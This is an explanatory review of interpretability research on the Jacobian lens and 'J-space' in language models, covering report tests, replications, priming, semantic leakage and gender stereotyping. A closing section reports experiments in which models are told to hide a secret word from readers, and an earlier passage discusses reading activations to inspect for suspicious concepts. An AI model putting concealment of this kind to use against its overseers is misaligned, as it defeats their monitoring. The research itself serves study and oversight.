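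Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the later layers don't act on them linearly. Yan and colleagues measured the error from both causes in the open model Qwen3-8B and found it was largest in the early layers, where the Jacobian lens also gives its least readable results.

### The J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its activation, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. With enough of them, a researcher could build almost any activation, which means that it says nothing about an activation that some combination of J-lens vectors matches it. The J-space therefore allows only a few vectors at a time, in positive amounts:

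h = Σ a_i v_i, with every a_i ≥ 0 and at most k vectors in the sum

Gurnee and colleagues usually set k at 25 or less. A negative amount of the "spider" vector would make the model less likely to say "spider", so the model wouldn't count as holding the concept ready for report.

Because of this limit, the J-space isn't a flat subspace. Adding two activations that each use 25 vectors can give one that needs 50 and so lies outside it. Most real activations also lie outside the J-space. Researchers divide such an activation into its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations across texts and positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "J-space" differently, to mean the range of layers in which the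 lens works best.

### Does report depend on the J-space?

In a simple test of report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories, such as animals and countries, always swapping in an item that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

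This shows that the vectors work, but the researchers chose them for their effect on words. Another direction might represent the same concept and affect the answer just as much. To check, they built a second set of concept vectors without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

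They repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same size:

| What the researchers swapped | Target among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the independent vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the independent vector | 5% |

The 5% might still come from the J-space. Later layers could compute the new concept from the changed remainder and write it into the J-space, which would then affect the answer. To prevent this, the researchers used a control called clamping. They ran the model unchanged and recorded how strongly the relevant J-lens vectors were active at each position and layer. Then they swapped the remainder again while holding those strengths at their recorded values, and the success rate fell to zero. The results were similar when they injected a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed a thought.

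The J-space part is naturally much smaller than the remainder, so scaling the two to equal size gave it more influence than it normally has. These figures therefore don't measure how much each part contributes to an ordinary report. The clamping result is more informative on that point, because even a large change to the remainder had no effect on the answer unless the J-space could change too.

### Layers and capacity

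The lens is most informative in the middle of the network, from about layer 38 to layer 92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. The lists of words are mostly noise in earlier layers and consist largely of the token the model is about to write in later ones. When Claude counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the next token.

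Several measurements change at about the same depths. Within the band, the scores peak sharply on a few words, and the same word tends to stay at the top from one position to the next. In the last layers, the top words suddenly become much better at predicting the next token. But all these measurements use the lens, so we can't tell from them whether the early layers hold nothing the model could say or hold something the lens can't read.

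Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on the lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and recorded which country the activation at each layer was closer to. In the early layers, the activation followed the blend fairly smoothly. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a certain point, then switched abruptly to the other. Something does change at that depth, though the early layers could still hold words in a form the lens misses. *U-Space* (2026) tried the R-Lens, a modified version of the lens designed to read earlier layers more cleanly, but it brought no improvement in the early layers on that paper's task, measuring a model's uncertainty.

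To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding more until another vector improved the result no more than a random direction would. The typical count was close to zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle band.

This is a count of vectors, and several can belong to one idea. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare it with the three or four items people can usually keep in working memory. They suspect counting tokens inflates the figure, because the words in a list often describe the same object or scene. Tests in which Claude read lists of words also suggest that the number of unrelated ideas is much smaller than 25.

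### A tense the model uses but does not name

Someone continuing a story in English about last summer has to put the verbs in the past tense but doesn't have to think of the word "past". Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this is also true of Claude by showing it the same passage after each of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which had to be a past-tense verb, and the other asked when the events took place.

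As Claude read the passage, the word "past" never appeared among the top words in the lens after the first question, but it did after the second. The tokens of the passage were identical, so the difference must have come from the question. Even when "past" did not appear, Claude's prediction matched the tense, so Claude was using the information in some other form.

The same thing happened with parts of speech. Claude correctly continued a passage with the adjective "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, the lens showed words related to "adjective" at three positions in the passage. In another passage, Claude used the British spelling "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few positions or none until Claude was asked for it.

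These examples show the difference between the two meanings of "could output if asked". Claude named the tense when asked. But when it was only predicting the next word, it held the tense in a form that guided its choice of verb and was not, as far as the lens can show, ready for report. A question can therefore change which concepts are ready for report, as well as reveal them. Anyone who asks a model about a passage and then finds the answer in its activations can't conclude that the answer would have been there without the question.

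Gurnee and colleagues describe the experiment through a handful of individual passages and don't give a rate over a large sample. They also put the question before the passage, so Claude could tell which information was relevant as it read. The paired questions don't test what happens when the question comes afterward, in which case the model might convert the information only on reaching the question, or not at all.

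### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the global workspace that Dehaene and colleagues propose for the brain. They support the comparison by arguing that the model can report and reuse what the J-space holds, that this is only a small part of what the model represents, and that the network distributes it widely.

For the last point, the researchers looked at the weights. In the middle band, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. A small set of attention heads also copied J-space contents from one position to another. When the researchers switched these heads off, 67% of the top 25 words remained in the lens at the most affected layers, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for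 random heads. So these heads matter much more for what is ready for report than for ordinary text prediction.

Dehaene and Naccache see many parallels with the brain but also some important differences. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, all-or-nothing surge of activity. The test with blended countries shows something like this, but Dehaene and Naccache consider the evidence incomplete. The brain also sustains a thought through loops between its regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise notes that a result about a single pass doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require. Gurnee and colleagues reply that many successive layers may serve some of the functions of a loop, and that a model can extend its processing by writing tokens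 and reading them again.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026). He argues that once the researchers drop recurrence and separate modules from the definition, little remains of the workspace except the ability to report. He suggests that "inner monologue" would describe the J-space just as well. He also objects to ending the band at layer 92. The last layers contain plenty of words that the model can say, and the researchers excluded these layers because the words matched the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact and had no principled definition for it.

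Much of this dispute concerns consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues use "access consciousness" for information available for reasoning and speech, and take no position on whether a model has subjective experience. Readiness for report doesn't depend on the answer, and the interpretation of the swaps and the passages about tense doesn't depend on the idea of a workspace.

### Replications on open models

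Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude, whose weights are not public, so tests on open models are important. Nanda and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. Swapping J-lens vectors changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. The lens also found intermediate concepts in tests with several languages and with misspelt words. Experiments with rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model is less capable. He still considers the core claims replicated.

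In Qwen, Nanda found two or three overlapping bands of layers where the original paper had one clear block. Hoel reproduces someone else's plots for a range of open models, and these also show no sharp division into three parts, though he cautions that the results are early and not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers made them look sharper. The range from 38 to 92 is therefore best treated as a measurement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and researchers need to find the useful layers again for each new model.

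The most negative result comes from *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, by a margin too small to matter. The code seems sound, because it reproduced the logit lens exactly when the author replaced J_ℓ with the identity matrix.

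Predicting the next token is the wrong test for the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues also found it to be the worst of the three lenses at that task, but they consider this an advantage because they want it to show concepts other than the next token. The GPT-2 test also covered words up to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens lost there too. That loss is more serious, but it still concerns words that appear in the text, not concepts that stay unspoken. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The result is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens works on small models, but it is weak evidence against using it on large ones.

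Other researchers can now run their own tests fairly easily. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and warns that it is easy to make a swap too strong in smaller models. A lens may also need refitting after further training. The available lens for a Gemma model came from its base version, so *Silent Dissent* (2026) computed a new one for the version trained to follow instructions. It also subtracted the rate at which unrelated control names reached the top 100 words, a sensible precaution because a long enough list will contain some relevant words by chance.

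### What the lens can miss or mistake

The lens looks for words that an activation could make the model say, so it is unsurprising that it finds them. The same reasoning weakens the test with independent concept vectors. The remainder is what is left after removing the best-fitting J-lens vectors, so it should have little direct effect on saying the word. The construction did not guarantee that an average over a thousand unrelated texts would predict what changes a report in a new one. It also did not guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" would produce the right number of legs, since the researchers had not given the lens either animal's leg count.

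In practice, the lens is also limited to listing single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". A reader may not recognise the fragment, and some concepts have no suitable token. Some vocabularies make a concept easier to detect. In Qwen, Nanda and his collaborators found single Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the lens when the model processed ambiguous sentences. That thought usually takes several tokens in English, so the same lens might miss it in a model with a mostly English vocabulary.

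Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that led up to it, then averaged the activations at the end of those passages. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model changed its answer from "Russian" to "German" after the template for "Tchaikovsky" was swapped with the one for "Beethoven". Swapping the vectors for the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not produce this change. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

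The lens also doesn't show how concepts fit together. If "Alice", "Bob" and "owes" all appear in a list, the list doesn't show who owes money to whom, or whether the model believes that anyone does. An experimental "oracle lens" produces short phrases instead. For a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug much better than separate words would. But it requires training two more models, and its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, after some rescaling.

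Training on next-token prediction could explain much of this without a workspace. A model that learns to predict text benefits from preparing words it may need later, and the Jacobian lens measures effects on later output. Gurnee and colleagues accept part of this explanation because they found the J-space in a base model that had no training as an assistant, so prediction can account for how the J-space arises. That doesn't make every word in the lens a prediction, since "spider" appeared when the model had no need to write it. The lens also misses some of what prediction uses, since "past" did not appear when Claude was choosing the next verb.

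Still, the two kinds of reading are hard to separate. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect that the lens averages. Some of these pairs are close together and mostly reflect the next few tokens. Others involve a position that influences many later ones or is influenced by many earlier ones, and they connect these pairs with more abstract concepts. They tried to build a lens for each kind of reading by keeping or removing the nearby pairs, but changes that strengthened or weakened one kind tended to do the same to the other. A word in the lens may therefore be an unspoken concept or just an upcoming word, and a researcher has to read on to see whether the model writes it.

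## Task-irrelevant concepts and priming in language models

While a language model copies a sentence about a painting, "orange" can be the top word in the Jacobian lens if the prompt has mentioned citrus fruit, even though the copying doesn't require that word. Psychologists would call this priming in a person. Before applying the same idea to a language model, we need to know when a concept is irrelevant to what the model is doing and what could have made it appear.

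### When a concept counts as irrelevant

A latent concept is task-irrelevant if the model doesn't need it for the current task. Researchers can test this by removing the concept, or swapping it for another, and checking whether the output changes. By this test, the same concept can be irrelevant to one task and relevant to another. For example, "Spanish" is irrelevant when Claude continues a Spanish passage but relevant when it names a famous author who wrote in that language.

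A concept can also seem unused because the model may not use it until later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which a user mentions taking some Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens showed "safe" and "maximum" if the dose was 1,000 mg, but "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Claude didn't need these words to read the sentence, but they matter for writing a good reply, which it hadn't started. In the base model, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

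A concept that a model must not mention can still help it do the task. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needed J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it. To leave out a word, a model has to keep track of which word it is, much as people do in Jacoby's exclusion task.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the passage. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions, although Claude never wrote one. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties. The answers changed to "65" and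 "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were.

A concept seems to enter the J-space when the model has to report it or use it in a later step. But "Spanish" was present even in tasks where swapping it had no effect, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what causes a concept to enter.

Researchers rarely run the removal test on every word they find. In most of the experiments below, a concept counts as irrelevant because researchers designed the visible task so that the model can do it without the concept. This doesn't show that the concept had no effect.

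### Reading a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words separated by commas, and applied the lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated the lens, including animals that came later in the list. In people, "bed", "rest" and "tired" similarly bring up "sleep". Nobody asked Claude to recall the list, so the experiment doesn't show that it would misremember one.

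The researchers counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer from 38 to 92. In a list of unrelated words, at each comma, about six of the words read so far were present. This number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out. Within a single layer, only one or two were present.

When the 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after Claude had read only the first few. The count can exceed 25 because it combines the top 25 entries from each of about fourteen sampled layers, for a total of about 350. Gurnee and colleagues think Claude was representing the category, and that the words for its members make up that representation, rather than that it was recalling 80 separate animals. If so, the counts of six unrelated words and 80 related ones don't measure the same capacity.

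A new category quickly replaced the old one. When eight colours followed eight animals, the first colour filled the lens with colour words and removed most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of twenty words, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. The researchers conclude that the old category disappears because a new one arrives, not merely because more text has passed.

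The evidence for this conclusion isn't decisive, because each new animal might reactivate the earlier ones. In Collins and Loftus's theory, reading "dolphin" would pass some activation back to "shark". A word's activation could then fade steadily by itself but persist as long as related words followed. To test this, researchers could follow the animals with filler that belongs to no category and see how long the animals keep appearing in the lens.

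Whether a concept appears may also depend on what else the model is doing. When the researchers told Claude to think about two concepts at once, both could appear, even at the same token. But Claude had difficulty working through several steps of arithmetic in the J-space while also holding another concept there.

### Mentioning, focusing and ignoring

In another set of experiments, Claude was told what to think about while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In one example, it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the lens over a range of layers, and "imagine", "thinking" and "focused" also appeared. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

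Copying the sentence doesn't require "orange", but following the instruction does, so the concept isn't entirely irrelevant here. A better test is a prompt that names a concept without asking the model to do anything with it. Gurnee and colleagues compared such mentions with three kinds of instruction, using five to eight phrasings of each and three sizes of Claude. For the thinking and arithmetic tasks, the results were:

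- With a mere mention, the concept reached the top of the lens on most trials.
- An instruction to focus on it raised the rate only modestly.
- An instruction such as "whatever you do, do not think about X" left the rate at about the level of a mention.
- An instruction such as "X is irrelevant to this task" lowered it well below a mention in every model, though not to zero.

Without any mention or instruction, the rate was close to zero.

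The researchers counted a trial as positive if the concept was the top word at any layer and any position in the copied text, so a concept that appeared once counted as much as one that stayed throughout. Mentioning a concept brings it up nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it, but the instruction might still keep the concept active for much longer.

A third task, silently counting the characters in each line, didn't follow the same pattern. Its results varied greatly with the wording of the instruction, which ranged from "count the characters" to "figure out the column number". In Claude Opus 4.5, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the phrasing.

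Gurnee and colleagues compare the failed prohibition with Wegner's white bear experiment. The likeness is only partial, because Wegner's students showed a rebound. Forbidding a concept did not raise it in Claude above the level produced by mentioning it, so naming the concept in the prohibition could account for the whole effect.

The lower rate after "irrelevant" is harder to explain this way, because that instruction names the concept too. The model must be using the meaning of the instruction to some extent. Someone inspecting a model should therefore check whether a suspicious word also appears in the lens on a control prompt that merely mentions it. If an email in the prompt contains the word "bribe", we would expect to find "bribe" in the lens even with an innocent model.

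### Trying not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what else appears when a model fails to suppress a concept. They told Claude and the base model to write a fixed sentence while either thinking or not thinking about one of 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names and the rest common nouns. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, and the concept reached the top five in the lens in nearly every trial, whatever the instruction.

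When the forbidden concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens showed "Golden" in the base model and both "bridge" and "damn" in the trained assistant. Across all 40 concepts, "damn" reached the top five on 82% of suppression trials in the assistant and 30% in the base model. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of these trials in the assistant and 17% in the base model. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words ever appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

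The researchers tentatively suggest that the words are a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents something about its own thinking. But they point out that they haven't shown that the failure causes these words, so we can't conclude that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed. The instruction alone might prompt the words, since people who write about trying not to think of something usually write about failing.

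The design can't separate these possibilities because suppression almost always failed, leaving hardly any successes for comparison. Researchers could instead remove the forbidden concept from the activations while the model copies. If "damn" still appeared, the instruction would be enough to explain it. The difference between the two models shows that training as an assistant strengthened the response, but it doesn't show what the model is responding to.

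### Priming in what models write

Other researchers have studied priming by changing the earlier text and measuring what the model predicts or writes. Kanishka Misra and colleagues did this in 2020 with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT gave a word a higher probability when a related word came earlier, but the effect shrank as the rest of the context narrowed down the possible words. Researchers still use this method, although BERT is now mainly of historical interest.

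In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) tested whether models reuse the structure of a sentence they have just read. English has two common ways to describe giving, the prepositional form ("gave the book to the man") and the double-object form ("gave the man the book"). The researchers had seven open base models read a sentence and then finish another that began, for example, "The student sent the". An automatic classifier labelled the form of each completed sentence. The ranges below cover the seven models.

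| Preceding text | Completions in the prepositional form | Completions in the double-object form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–10% | 1–4% |
| Unrelated sentence in the other form | 18–22% | 4–5% |
| Unrelated sentence in the same form | 24–31% | 7–12% |
| Sentence in the same form, with a noun repeated in the new sentence | 31–38% | 17–28% |

Much of the increase in the prepositional form came from reading about someone giving something to someone, which roughly doubled the rate even when the sentence used the double-object form. Matching the form added another 4 to 11 percentage points. Repeating a noun also helped, especially with the rarer double-object form.

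Completions that matched the first sentence in form also resembled it more in meaning and reused more of its words. In the model Phi-2, for example, matching completions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.36 to an unrelated first sentence, compared with 0.26 for the others. The researchers sorted the completions by form after the model had written them, so this doesn't show that priming the structure also primed the words. Some overlap also comes from the form itself, since two prepositional sentences are likely to share the word "to".

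The evidence is weaker in the completions that people labelled by hand. Among these 2,700 completions from three models, the prepositional form appeared in 15–22% after an unrelated sentence in the same form and in 6–11% with no preceding sentence. The difference was statistically reliable in only one model. Pucci and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, which is plausible because all three differences go in the expected direction. For the double-object form, there was almost no difference without a repeated noun.

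Priming by theme is harder to measure. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 17 models with matched pairs of conversations. One conversation might contain an evocative paragraph about the deep sea, and the other a dry one about the Dewey Decimal system for classifying books. Both then continued with the same neutral technical exchange, as a distraction, and the same creative task, such as inventing three codenames for a data compression library. Another model compared the answers and scored the theme's influence from 0 to 100.

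The scores ranged only from 43 to 52. Qin and colleagues write that current models repeat keywords but lack true thematic priming. Their results don't clearly support this, because their own scoring guide defines 45 to 60 as "strong" influence. They compare the models with five doctoral students who scored 100% on the whole benchmark, but it is unclear what perfect accuracy would mean for priming. The scoring rules also make it hard to separate themes from keywords. An answer with no words related to the theme could score at most 20, so a model that picked up only the mood of the deep sea would look almost unprimed.

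Models with higher priming scores also broke the task's format rules more often (correlation 0.63). Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models imitate style without extracting the underlying theme. It could also mean that some models follow instructions less closely, which would let the earlier text influence them more.

A person may forget what they read before a distraction, but in these short conversations the paragraph about the deep sea is still in the model's context during the creative task, and attention heads can retrieve information from it at any point. As with false memories of "sleep", a theme could be absent from the activations during the distraction and return when a question makes it useful. Checking this would require reading the activations during the distraction, and the benchmark measures only the answers.

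### Three explanations

These results are compatible with spreading activation, but they can also arise without it. In a language model, spreading would have to mean that one concept causes the model to add a related one to its activations. For example, a layer might read "shark" and add some "ocean", and a later layer might read "ocean" and add some "submarine". Adapting the arithmetic from the human theory gives:

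a_j(ℓ + 1) = a_j(ℓ) + Σ_i w_ij a_i(ℓ)

where a_j(ℓ) is the strength of concept j at layer ℓ, and w_ij is the strength of the learned link from concept i to concept j.

Models can compute one concept from another when a task requires it. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens output at successively later layers. Simulations by Abramski and colleagues don't show whether a word also activates associated words inside a model when the task doesn't require it, because they build spreading activation into their word networks and don't test for it in the models themselves.

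Similarity between word vectors offers a simpler explanation. The lens scores each word roughly by how well its J-lens vector lines up with the activation:

score of word j ≈ v_j · h

Suppose the activation contains only "shark", so h = v_shark, and all the vectors have length 1. Then "shark" scores 1. If the vectors for "whale" and "shark" have a similarity of, say, 0.6, "whale" scores 0.6 and ranks high, although nothing has activated it separately. Similarly, a single component for "animal" could make 80 animal words appear in the lens.

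One way to check for this is to rebuild the activation from as few J-lens vectors as possible, as in the definition of the J-space. In the example, "shark" alone would be enough, and "whale" would drop out. Gurnee and colleagues note that this method typically gives a less redundant list than ranking words by score, but they used ranks for their word lists. Some evidence for similarity also comes from outside the model. In 2023, Jan Digutsch and Michal Kosinski reported that overlap in meaning predicted priming more strongly in GPT-3 than in people.

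Similarity can explain why "whale" accompanies "shark", but not why a concept is active in the first place. Because the vectors for "orange" and "lemon" stay the same whatever the prompt says about them, their similarity can't explain why calling a concept irrelevant makes it less likely to appear.

The remaining explanation is that a model that has learned to predict text would show all these effects without a separate mechanism for priming. At a comma in a list of animals, the next word is probably another animal, so animals the model has not yet read should appear in the lens. After the first colour, more colours become likely and animals become unlikely. Words already in the prompt are also more likely to come up again, and writers tend to reuse sentence structures.

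The oracle lens, which describes activations in short phrases, offers some support. At most positions, its phrases looked like continuations of the text. In a piece of code, for example, its phrase after "for k" was ", v in list(d.items()". But at punctuation and line breaks, the phrases were often comments on the text. Just before the last line of a faulty function, the oracle lens produced "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error the code would cause. When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote only the expected line, "return d".

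Predicting only the next word can't explain "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". Predicting later words could, because the model might mention oranges after it finishes copying. But almost any word might appear later, so this explanation can't be refuted unless researchers measure how likely the word is to appear, for example by generating many continuations and counting how many contain it.

The three explanations overlap because words that often occur together tend to be associated, have similar vectors and predict each other. "Shark" and "ocean" are related in all three ways. Prediction and similarity seem enough to explain the word-list results. Explaining the instruction experiments also requires the model to have some control over which concepts it keeps active. None of these results requires activation to spread from one idle concept to another.

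### A test with mediated pairs

Mediated pairs, such as "lion" and "stripes", which are linked through "tiger", could separate the explanations. Researchers could choose words one, two and three links from a target in people's word associations, for example "tiger", "lion" and "mane" for the target "stripes". Each prompt would mention one of these words and then ask the model to copy an unrelated sentence. The researchers would rebuild the activation from a few J-lens vectors to measure how strongly the target was present, and compare the result with that for control words.

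Researchers would also need to hold the other two explanations constant. For each pair, they could measure the similarity of the vectors and the share of generated continuations that contain the target, then select pairs that match on both. This is an advantage over experiments on people, because researchers can at least measure the likely alternative explanations in a model.

They could then remove the middle concept. Simply removing "tiger" would also remove whatever its vector shares with "stripes", so they should take out only the part that doesn't overlap:

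u = v_tiger − ((v_tiger · v_stripes) / (v_stripes · v_stripes)) v_stripes

Removing the activation's component along u leaves the score of "stripes" unchanged at that layer. If the score falls in later layers, the model was probably using "tiger" to produce "stripes". As a control, researchers should remove a component of the same size along a random direction.

| Explanation | Effect of a longer chain, with similarity and prediction matched | Effect of removing "tiger" on "stripes" |
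|---|---|---|
| Spreading activation | "Stripes" gets weaker with each link | "Stripes" gets weaker in later layers |
| Similarity between vectors | No change | No change |
| Prediction | No change | Change only if "stripes" becomes less likely in continuations |

The experiment would need many chains, because an effect as small as mediated priming in people could easily be undetectable in a single pair.

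## When an unspoken concept predicts what the model does

Finding the concept "tiger" in a model's activations may or may not help predict what the model will write. Three claims need separate tests. The concept may correlate with some feature of the output, so that an observer who knows the concept is present can better predict that feature. It may cause the feature, so that changing the concept would change the output. Or it may have no effect on the current output but affect the model's answer to a different question.

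To put these more exactly, let Y(q, c) be the model's most likely output when it gets question q and holds concept c, and let c′ be another concept in c's place:

correlation: across many texts, outputs tend to differ between c and c′

causation: Y(q, c) ≠ Y(q, c′) when nothing else changes

effect only under another question: Y(q, c) = Y(q, c′), but Y(q′, c) ≠ Y(q′, c′) for some other question q′

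A concept in a model's activations may predict what the model does without causing it. Similarly, a barometer's reading correlates with tomorrow's rain, but moving the needle by hand won't change the weather.

### Predicting a response before the model writes it

Dong and colleagues found that probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt could predict the length of the response, the number of steps in a maths solution, and the animal that would appear in a story. The probes also predicted which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether an answer would be right, and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly.

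For the stories, a model read an opening sentence and had to add one that introduced an animal. The researchers left out responses that named the animal in the first two words, so a probe couldn't succeed just by reading the next token. They kept equal numbers of responses for each of the four most common animals, so chance accuracy was 25%. The probes predicted the animal better than chance in both base and instruction-trained models. Probes trained on one collection of stories also worked on another, though less well.

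Much of this may be predictable from the prompt alone. A reader could guess, without seeing the activations, that a story that opens beside a pond is likely to include a frog. Dong and colleagues compare these probes with random guessing, so the results don't show how much the activations improve on predictions from the prompt.

They also added responses cut off before the animal appeared, where the earlier text could narrow the options. A further test suggests that the result doesn't depend on these clues. When they applied the probes at different points in a response, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. The dip would be unexpected if the model chose an animal at the start and kept that choice throughout. The model may store its choice differently while it writes other words, or it may leave the choice partly open.

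Dong and colleagues say it is still unknown whether these activations influence the response. A probe may detect "frog" only because the prompt mentions a pond, while the model chooses its animal in some other way.

### Irrelevant details that affect the answer

Other researchers leave the activations alone and change the prompt. When GPT-4o had to continue "He likes yellow. He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this effect semantic leakage. They wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant concept, and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. Then they measured which of the two outputs was closer in meaning to the concept:

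Leak-Rate = average of s, where s = 1 if the output with the concept is closer, 0 if the control output is closer, and 0.5 if they tie

If the concept made no difference, the rate would be 50%. Across 13 models, it ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. The rate measures how often the output moves towards the concept but not how far, since a slight shift counts as much as a large one.

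Even a meaning that the text doesn't intend can affect what a model writes. After a sentence in which a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o continued "she got hurt in her" with "ankle". Readers in Reder's study had similar trouble with "drill" when the start of a sentence primed the wrong sense.

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether concepts leak because the model is building a consistent picture of one person, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. In the test prompts, the second sentence was about a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

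The same researchers then used 124 concepts that people associate with men or women. For example, they told a model that someone had walked past a cosmetics store and asked for the person's likely gender. For concepts associated with women, the model answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% after a neutral sentence. Across all the concepts, walking past shifted the answers 73% as much as direct involvement did, such as shopping at the store.

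In four base models, they also measured the probabilities of words such as "she" and "he" immediately after the sentence:

ΔLOR = log(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − log(P(female) / P(male)) without it

They reversed the sign for concepts associated with men, so a positive value always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.66 for walking past and 0.81 for direct involvement. If the logarithms are natural, 0.66 means the odds of the stereotyped gender nearly double.

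Learning to predict text could explain these results, because a writer who mentions koalas in a two-sentence text usually has a reason. The prompts were deliberately short, so the results may not carry over to long documents in which many concepts compete.

The researchers changed a word in the prompt and the output changed, which shows that the word had a causal effect. But they didn't read or alter the activations, so we can't tell whether the word affected the output through a concept the model could have reported or in some other way.

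### Secret words in stories

In *Guilt by Association*, the model is free to mention koalas. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026), by contrast, gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told them not to mention or hint at it. Each model then wrote a short story. None of the stories contained the secret word, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's story for "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

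To measure subtler traces, the researchers showed each model two of its own stories, written with different secret words, and asked which story went with a given word. Five models were right 64–79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below chance, at 42% and 45%.

A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, lowered the results for six of the seven models to between 9% and 30%, well below chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 was hiding "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed, so a reader looking for patience would naturally pick the other story. Sonnet 4.6 set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, but avoided that setting when the secret word was "lighthouse".

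The secret therefore affects the story under both instructions, but in opposite directions. An observer who knows only that "patience" is active can't tell whether the story will contain more patience or less.

The 420 trials reported for most models come from only fifteen words. These give 105 pairs of stories, each tested in both orders and for both words. Because the trials reuse the same few stories, significance tests that treat them as independent overstate the certainty. Repeating the experiment with two other sets of secret words gives more convincing evidence. Four of the five models tested scored 60–78%, and GPT-5.4 was again below chance.

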